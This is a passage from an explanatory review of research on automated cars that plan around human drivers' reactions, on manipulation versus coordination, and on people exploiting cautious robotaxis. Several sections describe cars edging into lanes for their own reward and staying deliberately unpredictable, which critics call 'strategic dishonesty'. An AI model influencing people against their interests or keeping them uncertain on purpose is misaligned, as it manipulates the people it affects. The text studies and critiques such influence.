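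The merging study also accidentally tested markers. Nobody told the drivers what the colours meant, but some learned to treat them as a warning. Of the 13 who noticed a difference, 5 took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead of the car, and 7 became more cautious. Markers might therefore help people predict automated cars but make human drivers harder for those cars to predict.

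## How people respond when an agent plans around their reactions

The automated car in the merging study planned its moves around the other driver's likely response. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) set out a version of this method in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, and many later researchers have built on it. They argued that a car becomes defensive and hard to read if it predicts where everyone is going and stays out of the way. Most drivers slow down when a car edges into the lane ahead of them, so a car that predicts this can edge over on purpose to open the gap it needs.

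### The calculation step by step

Sadigh (2017) gives the full method in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*. The car is the leader in a leader-follower game, and the driver is the follower.

1. Researchers first record people driving in a simulator. They apply inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the reward it seems to maximize. This produces a formula, *R*ₕ, for what drivers want, which is mainly to go fast without hitting anything.
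2. On the road, the software starts with a possible plan, *u*, for the car's next few moves.
3. It calculates the driver's best response to that plan, *h*\*(*u*), which is the *h* that maximizes *R*ₕ(*u*, *h*).
4. It scores the plan by the car's own reward, assuming that response.
5. It adjusts the plan to raise the score until no small change helps. The car then makes the first move, and the calculation starts again.

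To adjust the plan, the software has to know how much the driver's response changes when the plan changes. The driver's reward is at its maximum, so calculus gives

d*h*\*/d*u* = −(∂²*R*ₕ/∂*h*²)⁻¹ × ∂²*R*ₕ/∂*h*∂*u*.

Suppose a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second, and a car can move a fraction *u* of the way into the driver's lane. The driver picks the speed *h* that maximizes −(*h* − 30)² − 8*uh*, where the second term is the danger of driving fast towards a car in the way. Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives a best speed of 30 − 4*u*. The car gains a point for each metre per second by which the driver slows, and loses 4*u*² for the risk of edging over, so its score is 4*u* − 4*u*². This is highest at *u* = 1/2, when the driver slows to 28. A planner that treated the driver's speed as fixed would count only the risk and keep the car in its lane.

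Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a simple two-dimensional driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the comparison runs, they rewarded the car only for its own speed and safety. In the other runs, they also rewarded it for affecting the driver in a particular way.

| Effect rewarded | What the car did | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Moved in front of the driver | Drove more slowly |
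| Driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes | Moved towards the open side |
| Driver crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often |

All three effects were statistically significant, although real drivers didn't match the model's predictions exactly. The manoeuvres came out of the calculation; nobody had programmed them. The added rewards served neither the driver nor the traffic, but the same method can benefit a group. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses it to reorder cars so that a road can carry more of them.

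The calculation assumes that the designers know how drivers respond, that the response stays the same, and that drivers don't plan around the car in turn.

### Drivers differ, and so do their responses to different cars

The 2016 method uses the same formula to model every driver, though some people never brake to let anyone in and others gladly make room. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) had the car edge forward, observe the driver's reaction and update its estimate of the driver's style or attention. This probing worked significantly better than passive observation.

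But an agent that probes can only choose among the kinds of driver its designers thought of. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, studied 19 people in a simulator who had to decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car. Their decisions changed when the car briefly slowed down but not when it briefly sped up. A driver who worked out the best response to the car's motion should have reacted to both.

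The 2016 method also assumes that the driver correctly foresees the car's next few moves. A driver who wrongly thinks a slowing car is about to leave the motorway will respond to the expected exit rather than to the car's actual plan.

People's responses also depend on how the car behaves, so a formula learned from one kind of encounter may fail in another. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, had 50 New York drivers meet automated cars at virtual-reality junctions with yield signs. Each driver met three cars, four times each. One never yielded, another always slowed to a crawl before entering the junction, and the third used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to respond to the driver.

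In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used the recordings to estimate response maps, which are formulas that predict how a driver accelerates and brakes from where both cars have been over three seconds, allowing half a second for reaction time. In one layout, where the automated car crossed first, drivers braked as the yielding or responsive car came close. They accelerated when they met the car that never yielded, apparently because they expected it to clear the junction quickly. In another layout, drivers accelerated earlier when they met the yielding car.

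In Yang and colleagues' trials, the human driver went first in 76% of encounters with the yielding car, 58% with the responsive car and 5% with the car that never yielded. The yielding car still went first about a quarter of the time, probably because drivers didn't trust it to yield. They said they could not tell whether the slowly creeping car would wait, and it made them more hesitant than either of the other cars did. The responsive car was the least stressful, and the car that never yielded was the most stressful.

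This is fairly good evidence that drivers respond to a car's style, but the individual maps are less certain because some are based on fewer than ten trials. The three cars also looked identical and appeared in random order, so drivers had little chance to learn what each one would do.

### Influence that fades

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested what happens when people do have time to learn. Their automated car used the leader-follower method, with a reward for slowing the human driver and a penalty for crashing. Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. Each participant met the car 36 times, split evenly between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

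Forty-five online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. They chose to pass significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first (*Z* = −5.80, *p* < 0.001). The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start.

Another ten people drove in person with a wheel and pedals. In all three settings, they travelled significantly further in the final encounter than in the first. The researchers had already made them practise without the automated car until they consistently reached expert scores, so the improvement came from learning to anticipate the car and avoid it, not just from better driving.

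In the earlier example, suppose that after several encounters the driver slows by only 1 metre per second for a full lane's intrusion, instead of 4. If the car still moves halfway over, its score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than staying in its lane. With an up-to-date model, it would move over by only an eighth of a lane and gain almost nothing. The lane plan for the weaving ramp could go out of date in the same way.

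People had a strong reason to resist in these experiments, because the car was rewarded for slowing them down, which lowered their score. Drivers might keep accepting influence that helps them, but the experiments did not test that.

### Drivers who plan in turn

In Sadigh's model, the human driver takes the car's plan as given and never tries to change it. Sadigh concedes that this assumption would not work with an adversary, but argues that people don't solve games in everyday traffic the way they do in chess. That argument is reasonable for a single merge between strangers, but weaker when people meet the same software every day, because they can discover what makes it back off without solving a game. A driver who speeds up whenever the car edges over may teach a learning car to stay in its lane, and a car that yields readily lets people take the lead from the start.

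Sagheb and colleagues simulated a driver who switches roles like this. The driver responds to the car at first, starts to lead if the car has cut in during more than three of the last six encounters, and goes back to responding after a crash. Over 100 encounters, a car using the standard method had more collisions and less influence than one whose software allowed for the switch.

### Tracking a driver who changes

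The framework that Sagheb and colleagues propose separates two things that the car cannot observe directly. The driver's current strategy, *z*, might be aggressive or defensive. The rule by which that strategy changes, *φ*, might be "slow down if the car cuts in". Both evolve with the physical situation, *s*, and the actions of the car and the driver, *a* and *h*:

*z*(next) = *g*(*s*, *a*, *h*, *z*, *φ*) and *φ*(next) = *G*(*s*, *a*, *h*, *φ*).

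Earlier methods left out *φ* or kept it constant. Here the software assigns probabilities to the possible values of *z* and *φ* and updates them after seeing what the driver does. It chooses actions for their effect on both this encounter and later ones. So a cut-in that works today may score badly because it makes the driver more aggressive next week. The full calculation is slow, so designers often have to simplify it.

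A simplified version controlled a drone that crossed the path of 11 people as they walked across a room. Each person had 25 encounters with this drone and 25 with one that used the standard method. The new drone's reward included keeping people uncertain about its aims, so it sometimes gave way early and sometimes late. It spent significantly less time than the standard drone backing up to let people pass. The standard drone backed up more towards the end than at the start, but the increase was not statistically significant.

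In the driving test, 20 people each had 180 encounters with a car, meeting each of three versions 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One version used the standard method, one added random noise to that method, and one used a close approximation of the full framework. All three influenced drivers at first, but only the third version kept doing so. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection.

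Because each person served as their own comparison, these small groups are enough to show that people can adapt within a few dozen encounters, but not how many drivers would adapt or how quickly. The 20 drivers were college-aged, and 16 were men. Several of the statistical tests also treat repeated trials by one person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Drivers lost only points for crashing in the simulator, so they could challenge the car at little risk. They also met it again within moments, while a commuter might meet a similar car a few times a week among hundreds of others. Influence could therefore fade more slowly on real roads, although a large fleet running the same software would give people more practice. All these tests involved one machine and one person at a time, and Sagheb and colleagues leave open how to influence several people at once.

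### The price of staying unpredictable

Drivers found it harder to predict the car that kept its influence than either of the other two, and felt they had to change their own driving more. This is a serious drawback if people need to predict the agents around them in order to act safely.

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to measure the downside of planning around people's reactions. Each of 30 drivers merged 20 times with each of three cars. One car was transparent and accommodating, one was deliberately unpredictable, and one switched between the two styles depending on how recent merges had gone.

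| Median rating out of 7 | Transparent | Unpredictable | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |

The switching car held drivers back about as well as the unpredictable one. Drivers trusted it slightly more than the unpredictable car, but much less than the transparent one. The transparent car became less effective at holding drivers back as they learned that it would give way.

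A car may be able to keep its influence over drivers even if they can predict it. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going gets the other to yield, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the car that never yielded went first 95% of the time. Mun and colleagues simulated a car that was both assertive and predictable, and it held drivers back no better than the accommodating one. But they had programmed the simulated drivers to become aggressive once their uncertainty about the car was low, so this result is weak evidence about real people. None of these studies tested a predictably assertive car on human drivers over many encounters. Such a car could crash if some drivers refused to give way.

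### Where coordination ends and manipulation begins

Sagheb and colleagues define influence as behaviour that changes what the human does and raises the robot's reward. The definition doesn't require the human to benefit, so it covers both help and manipulation.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) simulates a car that influences a driver for the driver's benefit. The car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. If that speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 metres per second, the car heads for the widest gap in the next lane and slows down to block the driver, who then moves into the gap. Sadigh and colleagues' car, by contrast, could merge in front of someone to reach its own destination sooner. The two look much the same to the driver being influenced, because in both cases a car gets in the way.

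Benefiting the driver is not enough to make the influence acceptable, because the helpful car acts on a guess. A driver who wanted to stay in the lane for the next exit would be worse off. Another test is whether the influence would still work if the driver understood it. A driver who knew what the helpful car was doing could change lanes sooner, whereas one who realizes that a car cuts in because people brake for it has a reason to stop braking, much as Sagheb and colleagues' participants learned to do. But influence can pass this test and still be closer to coercion than coordination, since people who fully understand a car that never yields still give way to it, but only to avoid a crash.

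Keeping people uncertain fails the test, because it works only while they can't tell what the car will do. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025) note in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* that critics could call it "a form of strategic dishonesty". They propose that the car commit publicly to a rule for signalling, such as when it will nudge forward at a junction.

An example based on their model shows how far openness can help. Suppose the car goes first in 10% of encounters and waits in the rest. A driver who sets off without checking gains 1 if the car waits and loses 8 if it goes. A driver who checks first loses 1 if the car waits and nothing if it goes. Checking is worthwhile only when the chance that the car will go is at least 20%, so without a signal drivers don't check. Suppose the car then adopts a public rule: it nudges forward every time it is about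 to go, and also in four-ninths of the encounters in which it is about to wait. After a nudge, the chance that it will go is exactly 20%. If drivers check when the two choices are equally good, they check after every nudge, which means in half of all encounters, and never crash.

However, the driver's average result is 0.1, the same as with no signal. If the car nudged only when it was about to go, there would still be no crashes, and the driver would average 0.9. The extra nudges serve only the car's objective in this model, which is to make people drive cautiously. A public rule removes the deception, but the car can still withhold information that would help the driver. Peng and colleagues tested their approach only in simulation, and it depends on drivers knowing the rule and trusting the signal.

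Another safeguard is to include the driver's interests in the car's objective. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) argues that cars should plan to be courteous as well as efficient, and *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) replaces the car's own reward with a joint reward for both drivers. A joint reward still allows one driver to lose if the other gains more.

A system-optimizing car might slow one driver to save time for fifty others. Traffic lights also delay some people to help others, but drivers know the rules and a public authority sets them. A fleet operator that wants to delay strangers to improve traffic has a much better case if it publishes its rule and lets a public authority limit how much time any one driver can lose.

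## When people exploit cautious agents

Some of the cars in the influence experiments kept their effect on drivers by not yielding or by staying hard to predict. A cautious car yields predictably, which gives other people a reason to push ahead of it. With the chicken payoffs used earlier, a driver does better by going whenever the chance that the other car also goes is below 1/12. If a car always yields, that chance is zero, so a driver who knows this does better by cutting in every time.

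The threshold depends on how bad a crash would be. If the penalty for a crash is *L* points instead of 10, going is the better choice only when the chance that the other car goes is below 1/(*L* + 2). For a penalty of 1,000 points, that is about one in a thousand. Few human drivers give way that reliably, so it makes sense to wait even for someone who will probably give way. An automated car that never gets tired or impatient might be reliable enough to make going the better choice.

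### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game of chicken to people crossing the street. Pedestrians today usually wait for cars even where they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, and the driver might be drunk or distracted, unlike a self-driving car. In a summary for city planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball suggests that in a city full of self-driving cars, people could cross wherever they liked and cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane. He suggests that cars would become slow in dense city centres, and more people might walk or cycle instead.

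The argument applies only if the car has enough distance to stop. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h. So pedestrians would have the most power on streets where traffic is already slow.

A fine for jaywalking might discourage people from stepping out in front of cautious cars in the middle of a block. "Exploitation" fits that case better than it fits a marked crossing, where the law often gives pedestrians priority already and a car that always stops would only let them use it.

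Courtesy may also hold people back. Many pedestrians would not stop a car full of passengers just to save themselves ten seconds.

The most serious objection is that people can't be sure what the car will do. A pedestrian has to recognize that the car is automated, trust its sensors, and judge its braking distance. As long as most cars have human drivers, mistaking one for an automated car could be fatal. Even in Yang and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, where a crash couldn't hurt anyone, some drivers apparently didn't trust the yielding car to wait. In *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball told the mapping company HERE that the model is "certainly not a prediction", since several outcomes are possible.

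### What drivers did in front of Waymo's cars

The cut-ins in Waymo's recordings are better evidence about drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues measured the gap at each cut-in in front of the Waymo car or in front of a human driver within 75 metres of it. The gap ran from the rear bumper of the car cutting in, at the moment it crossed into the lane, to the front bumper of the car behind.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
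|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the car behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car left it about 2 metres less room. These cut-ins also happened at higher speeds, which could have distorted the comparison, so the researchers repeated it for cars travelling at similar speeds. The difference shrank only slightly, to 1.74 metres, a distance a car covers in an eighth of a second at 50 km/h.

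The two groups overlap a great deal. If you picked one cut-in at random from each, the one in front of the Waymo car would have the shorter gap only about 57% of the time.

The counts don't show whether drivers prefer to cut in front of Waymo cars. Each scene contained one Waymo car and possibly many human drivers, and the study doesn't report how many of those human drivers another car had the chance to cut in front of. It also includes only the gaps that drivers accepted. Without data on the gaps they rejected, the researchers can't tell whether drivers were willing to accept less room or just encountered different gaps.

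### Exploitation or accurate judgement

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately take gaps that they would not risk with a human behind them, because they know the Waymo car will not speed up to close the gap or honk. Or they may have learned, perhaps unconsciously, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, which makes a shorter gap in front of it less dangerous. Both explanations could be true of the same driver.

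Drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car were usually going faster than it was, so the gap behind them was growing. In 91.4% of these cut-ins, the gap was not closing at the moment of entry. These figures count against the researchers' own argument for exploitation, which is that drivers approached the Waymo car at higher closing speeds, as if they expected it to make room.

This makes a short gap much less dangerous. Suppose one driver enters 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo car and 6.9 km/h faster, and another enters 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver and 3.8 km/h faster. If all four cars keep their speeds, the first gap will be as long as the second after about 2.3 seconds. Drivers may brake once they are in the lane, though, as happened in the one cut-in that the researchers replay in detail. At the most dangerous moment, the Waymo car would have hit the other car 1.1 seconds later if neither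 had changed speed. But the Waymo car was already the faster of the two when the other car entered the lane, so this example belongs to the other 8.6%.

The shortest gaps are also hard to explain as exploitation. Gaps under 5 metres are less common in front of Waymo cars than in front of human drivers, but they should be more common if drivers thought they could safely cut in front of a Waymo car at any distance. The researchers suggest that the Waymo car's braking prevents such gaps from lasting. Human drivers may also follow more closely, which leaves less room for anyone who cuts in front of them.

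In the two seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo car typically slowed by only 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for a human driver. Its passengers would hardly notice, though in dense traffic even light braking can grow into a stop-and-go wave. The recordings are at least as consistent with drivers judging accurately as with drivers exploiting the car, but we can't tell which explanation is right because nobody asked the drivers what they were thinking.

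### What other road studies found

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, studied 7,636 lane changes from the same Waymo dataset and found no sign that people drive more aggressively in front of Waymo's cars. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the lane changes into two groups. The lane changes they labelled cooperative took longer on average (4.6 seconds, compared with 3.6), crossed the lane line at a smaller angle, and didn't gain speed. Human drivers' lane changes were cooperative 61% of the time in front of a Waymo car and 57% of the time in front of another human.

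These results don't contradict the shorter gaps, since a driver can move over gently and still leave little room. However, Chung and colleagues warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies, a weakness both studies share, and they present their work mainly as a method.

Chung and colleagues also estimated what each vehicle gained from cooperating or not. Few lane changes resembled a game of chicken: 4 from the point of view of the driver changing lanes, and 54 from that of the driver behind. But the data include only completed lane changes, so they miss the cases where chicken matters most, when a driver tried to move over and backed off because the other driver refused to yield.

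In the simulations, cooperation grew as vehicles met repeatedly. This is weak evidence against exploitation, because each simulated driver had to be either always cooperative or always uncooperative. None could cooperate with people while taking advantage of automated cars, which is the behavior the exploitation argument predicts.

Field experiments give more direct evidence, although they are small. Chung and colleagues describe a 2022 test by Soni and colleagues in which 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps with an automated car than with a human driver. In a 2020 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people followed an automated car differently only when they could see that it was automated. Drivers can't exploit a car's caution until they recognize that it is automated or notice how it behaves.

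### A model in which cut-ins slow the whole road

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* models what would happen if exploitation became normal. It treats a cut-in as a leader-follower game in which the human driver leads and wants to go faster without crashing. The driver expects an automated car behind to brake, which would end the danger within a second or two, but expects a human to keep going, which would prolong it for the full ten seconds that the simulated driver looks ahead.

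The simulated driver accepts a gap of 12 metres in front of an automated car but needs about 23 metres in front of a human-driven car. Gaps between these two lengths form the "exploitation window", in which drivers cut in on automated cars but not on each other.

The next step is to calculate how these cut-ins affect the whole road. If a share *m* of vehicles is automated and the types mix at random, the extra disturbance is proportional to

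*m*(1 − *m*) × (share of gaps inside the window) × (time that a cut-in disturbs traffic).

Each of these cut-ins needs one human driver and one automated car, so the first term is largest when *m* is 50% and less than a fifth of that size when *m* is 5%. The model then treats the disturbance as extra vehicles on the road, which lowers everyone's speed.

The simulated road's capacity falls by about 7%, from 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour, when half the vehicles are automated. Capacity is lowest when about 45% of vehicles are automated, and it exceeds that of all-human traffic only when more than 85% are. The low point is slightly below 50%, probably because the model also assumes that automated cars change lanes more selectively, which makes traffic calmer as their share grows.

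Several assumptions drive these results:

- Every human driver recognizes automated cars and knows that they will yield.
- Automated cars always do yield, and drivers expect other human drivers never to make room.
- Automated cars are spread randomly through the traffic, not clustered.
- A cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds, ten times as long as an ordinary lane change.
- In the traffic simulation, the window runs from 10 to 30 metres, which is nearly twice as wide as the one the game produced.

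The estimated loss of capacity depends heavily on the assumption that a cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds. If the disturbance lasted only 5 seconds, the loss would shrink to about 1%. The share of drivers who recognize automated cars and know they will yield matters just as much, because it multiplies the same term. If only a quarter of drivers did, the loss would also be about 1%, even with 20-second disturbances.

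The Waymo recordings suggest that the simulated window is too wide. In the model, nobody cuts in front of a human driver with less than 23 metres to spare, but in the recordings more than 1,600 drivers did so with less than 10. The two median gaps in the recordings, 7.58 and 9.57 metres, differ by only 2 metres, whereas the simulated window is 20 metres wide. With 30 vehicles per kilometre, the model's formula puts about 36% of all gaps between 10 and 30 metres but only 5% between the two medians. This suggests a disturbance about one-seventh as large as the simulated one, though the estimate is rough because medians are not thresholds and the recordings include many roads slower than the one in the model.

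The model is a useful warning that harm might not grow steadily with the number of automated cars, and that a trial with only a few such cars could miss the harm. The 45% figure is much less reliable, because nobody has calibrated the model against real traffic.

### Taking advantage of machines outside traffic

On the road, it is hard to separate people's willingness to exploit a machine from their belief that it will brake, but laboratory games can separate the two. In 2021, Karpus and colleagues reported experiments with 604 people in the United States, about two-thirds of whom played a trust game for points worth real money. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses either 70 points for each player or 100 points for themselves and none for the first player.

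The second player already knows that the first player has cooperated, so they have nothing left to predict and risk nothing by being selfish. When the first player was human, 75% of the Americans chose the fair split, but only 34% did when it was an AI agent. Most of the Americans (83%) had predicted that the AI would cooperate.

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the experiments with 600 people in Japan. 66% of second players chose the fair split with a human and 56% with an AI, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results followed a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time.

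| Share of people who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

Feelings may explain part of the difference between the countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States.

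There is good evidence that people in Japan are less inclined to exploit cautious agents in this way than people in the United States, so a driving style that discourages American drivers from cutting in might be needlessly aggressive in Tokyo. Karpus and colleagues conclude that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, but that is too strong. Fewer than 100 people made each of the trust-game choices, and a moderate tendency to exploit the AI would still fit the data.

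The American results weaken the objection that courtesy will protect automated cars, because participants there were much less considerate towards a machine than towards a person. But each participant played only once and couldn't get hurt. The AI also had no passengers, whereas somebody who cuts off a robotaxi delays the people inside it and perhaps the drivers behind. Courtesy towards those people could still give automated cars some protection.

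### How firm a car would have to be

*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* proposes one remedy, which is for automated cars to refuse some cut-ins. In the chicken game, a car has to refuse in slightly more than one encounter in twelve to make a driver who knows the rate wait. Refusing too rarely is worse than never refusing, because at a rate of 5%, for example, an informed driver still goes and 5% of encounters end in a crash. A rate above the threshold protects only drivers who know about it and are paying attention.

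No company could let its cars hit people to discourage exploitation, so in practice a firm car would hold its speed at first and brake if the other driver kept coming. This is safer than never braking but discourages people less. Suppose that when both cars go, both brake hard and score 0 instead of −10. Going is then the driver's better choice unless the firm car goes more than half the time. Drivers could also learn that the car always brakes in the end, and its influence would then fade, as it did in Sagheb and colleagues' experiments.

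Random refusals would also make the car harder to predict, and drivers in Mun and colleagues' study distrusted a deliberately unpredictable car. A consistent rule would be easier to learn. For example, the car could make room for drivers who signal early but hold its speed when someone tries to squeeze in at the last moment.

The car could also follow the vehicle ahead so closely that nobody can fit in between. The exploitation-window model suggests closing gaps to less than 12 metres in busy weaving areas. But at the model's free-flow speed of 30 metres per second, a car covers 12 metres in 0.4 seconds, which is dangerously little time if the vehicle ahead brakes. Such a short gap also leaves no room to damp a stop-and-go wave. Alhuraish and colleagues instead recommend leaving at least 2 metres of extra space to allow for shorter cut-ins. That would be safer for passengers, but it might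 invite more people to cut in.

### More assertive robotaxis

Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" on public roads, according to Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, quoted in the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said Waymo needed this to expand in busy San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. His quoted remarks don't mention people exploiting cautious cars.

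The article also describes a pedestrian in a crosswalk who was startled when a Waymo car accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. A human driver might well have done the same, but the pedestrian had expected the car to be more patient. He guessed correctly that Waymo had changed the software. Briefly's *Driverless taxis are beginning to react like humans* quotes the counterargument that an assertive car is "more predictable" because it behaves as people expect other drivers to. An assertive car could be more predictable and still surprise people at first, since those who have learned to expect a very cautious car will misjudge it until they get used to the change.

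It is unclear how the change has affected safety. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, worries that it undermines the main argument for self-driving cars. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports a 96% lower rate of injury crashes at intersections. Neither figure compares the cars before and after the change, so assertive driving could have made them slightly safer or slightly less safe.

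None of these reports measures whether people now cut in less. The study of cut-ins can't show this either, because Waymo introduced the dataset it uses in 2021, and the recordings probably show Waymo's earlier, more cautious driving. A good test would compare the gaps that drivers accept on the same streets before and after the software changed.

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department acted after three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt at the construction site. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then withdrew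 from freeways in all its markets, although the order covered only California.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan argues that the software does poorly in situations that people handle through social understanding, such as a police car weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. Assertive driving isn't given as the cause in these reports, and the ban doesn't prove that firmness failed. Still, the incidents show a risk that any firm car would face. Holding its speed may be reasonable when a commuter tries to squeeze in, but it is dangerous when a police car has good reason to block the road.

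### Unmarked cars and enforcement

If people take advantage only of cars they recognize as automated, a manufacturer could make those cars look like any other. Suppose automated cars always yield and human drivers go in half of all chicken encounters. A driver who can't tell them apart should wait as long as the chance of meeting a car that goes is above 1/12, which is true until five-sixths of the cars are automated. The risk of meeting a human driver who goes would therefore deter people from exploiting automated cars for most of the transition.

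However, hiding automation would also remove information that helps people stay safe. A driver who knows that the car ahead is automated can allow for how it drives, and a pedestrian can look for a signal instead of trying to make eye contact with a driver. The disguise would also be imperfect, because robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors and drivers could learn to recognize other automated cars by the way they move.

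Enforcement would let the car stay cautious and visible. A driver facing a car that always yields earns 3 points by cutting in and 2 by waiting, so an expected penalty worth more than 1 point would make waiting the better choice. Cutting in usually saves a few seconds, so the fines could be small if the police caught people often. The cars could supply the evidence, since they already record the movements of the vehicles around them. But a city that did this would be using thousands of private cars for police surveillance.

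Millard-Ball considers removing crosswalks, putting up fences along the pavement and punishing jaywalkers more often. These measures would keep cars moving, but people on foot would walk further and wait longer. Millard-Ball also describes an alternative, which is to give pedestrians priority on busy city streets and make cars drop their passengers at the edge of the district.

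## Effects on how people treat one another

Drivers can take advantage of a cautious robotaxi by cutting in on it. Automation can also change how drivers treat each other, even when people are still in control of their cars.

### Why taking turns pays

Shirado and colleagues use two quantities to describe the value of reciprocity, or taking turns to give way, in the game of chicken. A driver gains *b* from an unobstructed trip and loses *c* by swerving off the road to let the other car pass. The table shows one driver's result for the illustrative values *b* = 10 and *c* = 6.

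| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **You go straight** | 0 (crash) | *b* = 10 |
| **You swerve** | *b* − *c* = 4 | *b* − *c* = 4 |

Each driver averages 4 if both swerve every time, and *b* − *c*/2, or 7, if they take turns. As with the earlier payoffs, neither can gain by breaking the pattern of taking turns. But one driver has to give way first, with no assurance that the other will give way next time.

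Automatic steering changes the top-left cell. If both drivers go straight, both cars swerve at the last moment, and each driver gets *b* − *c*\*, where *c*\* is the points a driver loses in the automatic swerve. With *c*\* = 5, each gets 5 points. Going straight is now the better choice whatever the other driver does, so both go straight and get 5, although taking turns would still earn them 7.

The game that Shirado and colleagues call a prisoner's dilemma fits that label only loosely. In a standard prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate do better than two who both refuse, whereas here drivers earn 4 if both swerve and 5 if both go straight. There is a dilemma only when drivers would earn more by taking turns than by both going straight, which requires *c*\* to be more than half of *c*. With *c*\* = 2, both drivers would get 8 by going straight every time and would have no reason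 to take turns.

### Three hundred people and two robot cars

Shirado and colleagues tested this in their robot-car experiment. They had 150 pairs of people in the United States play ten rounds each, steering by a camera on each car. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. The bonus for a round started at $1.50 and fell to zero over 30 seconds, and players earned nothing if they crashed.

Every car warned its driver when it came close to an obstacle. Some cars also stopped once automatically, some steered off the road if the driver kept going, and some did both. Partners always had the same aids and knew it. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

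| Share of rounds | Manual | Automatic braking | Automatic steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one driver gave way, no messages | 34.6% | 48.6% | 4.7% |
| Pair took turns, no messages | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Pair took turns, with messages | 24.7% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Crashes, no messages | 10.7% | No significant change | Significantly fewer |

Automatic steering made the drivers safer and ended turn-taking. Automatic braking made people more willing to give way but did not measurably reduce crashes.

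Timing explains much of the difference. A concession works only if the other driver sees it early enough to go through. Automatic braking slowed the cars, which gave drivers time to see it. With automatic steering, drivers sped up and left the swerve to the software, so even a driver who gave way usually did so too late to help. Messages mattered when the driver who had benefited then had to return the favour. Drivers with manual cars sent a message in 42.3% of rounds, compared with only 15.3% for those with automatic steering, whose cars had often passed each other before the message could arrive.

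Shirado and colleagues also scored how much each driver gave to the other. The share of purely self-interested driving rose from 13.6% with manual control to 79.3% with automatic steering. But automatic swerves don't count as giving, so part of this rise comes from how the score is defined.

Although turn-taking ended, drivers with automatic steering finished 2.5 seconds sooner on average than manual drivers and earned 12.5 cents more per round. They also earned more than the pairs who took turns. The automatic swerve apparently cost drivers so little money that taking turns could add little to their earnings. People were still more satisfied with a partner who gave way, regardless of how much they earned themselves.

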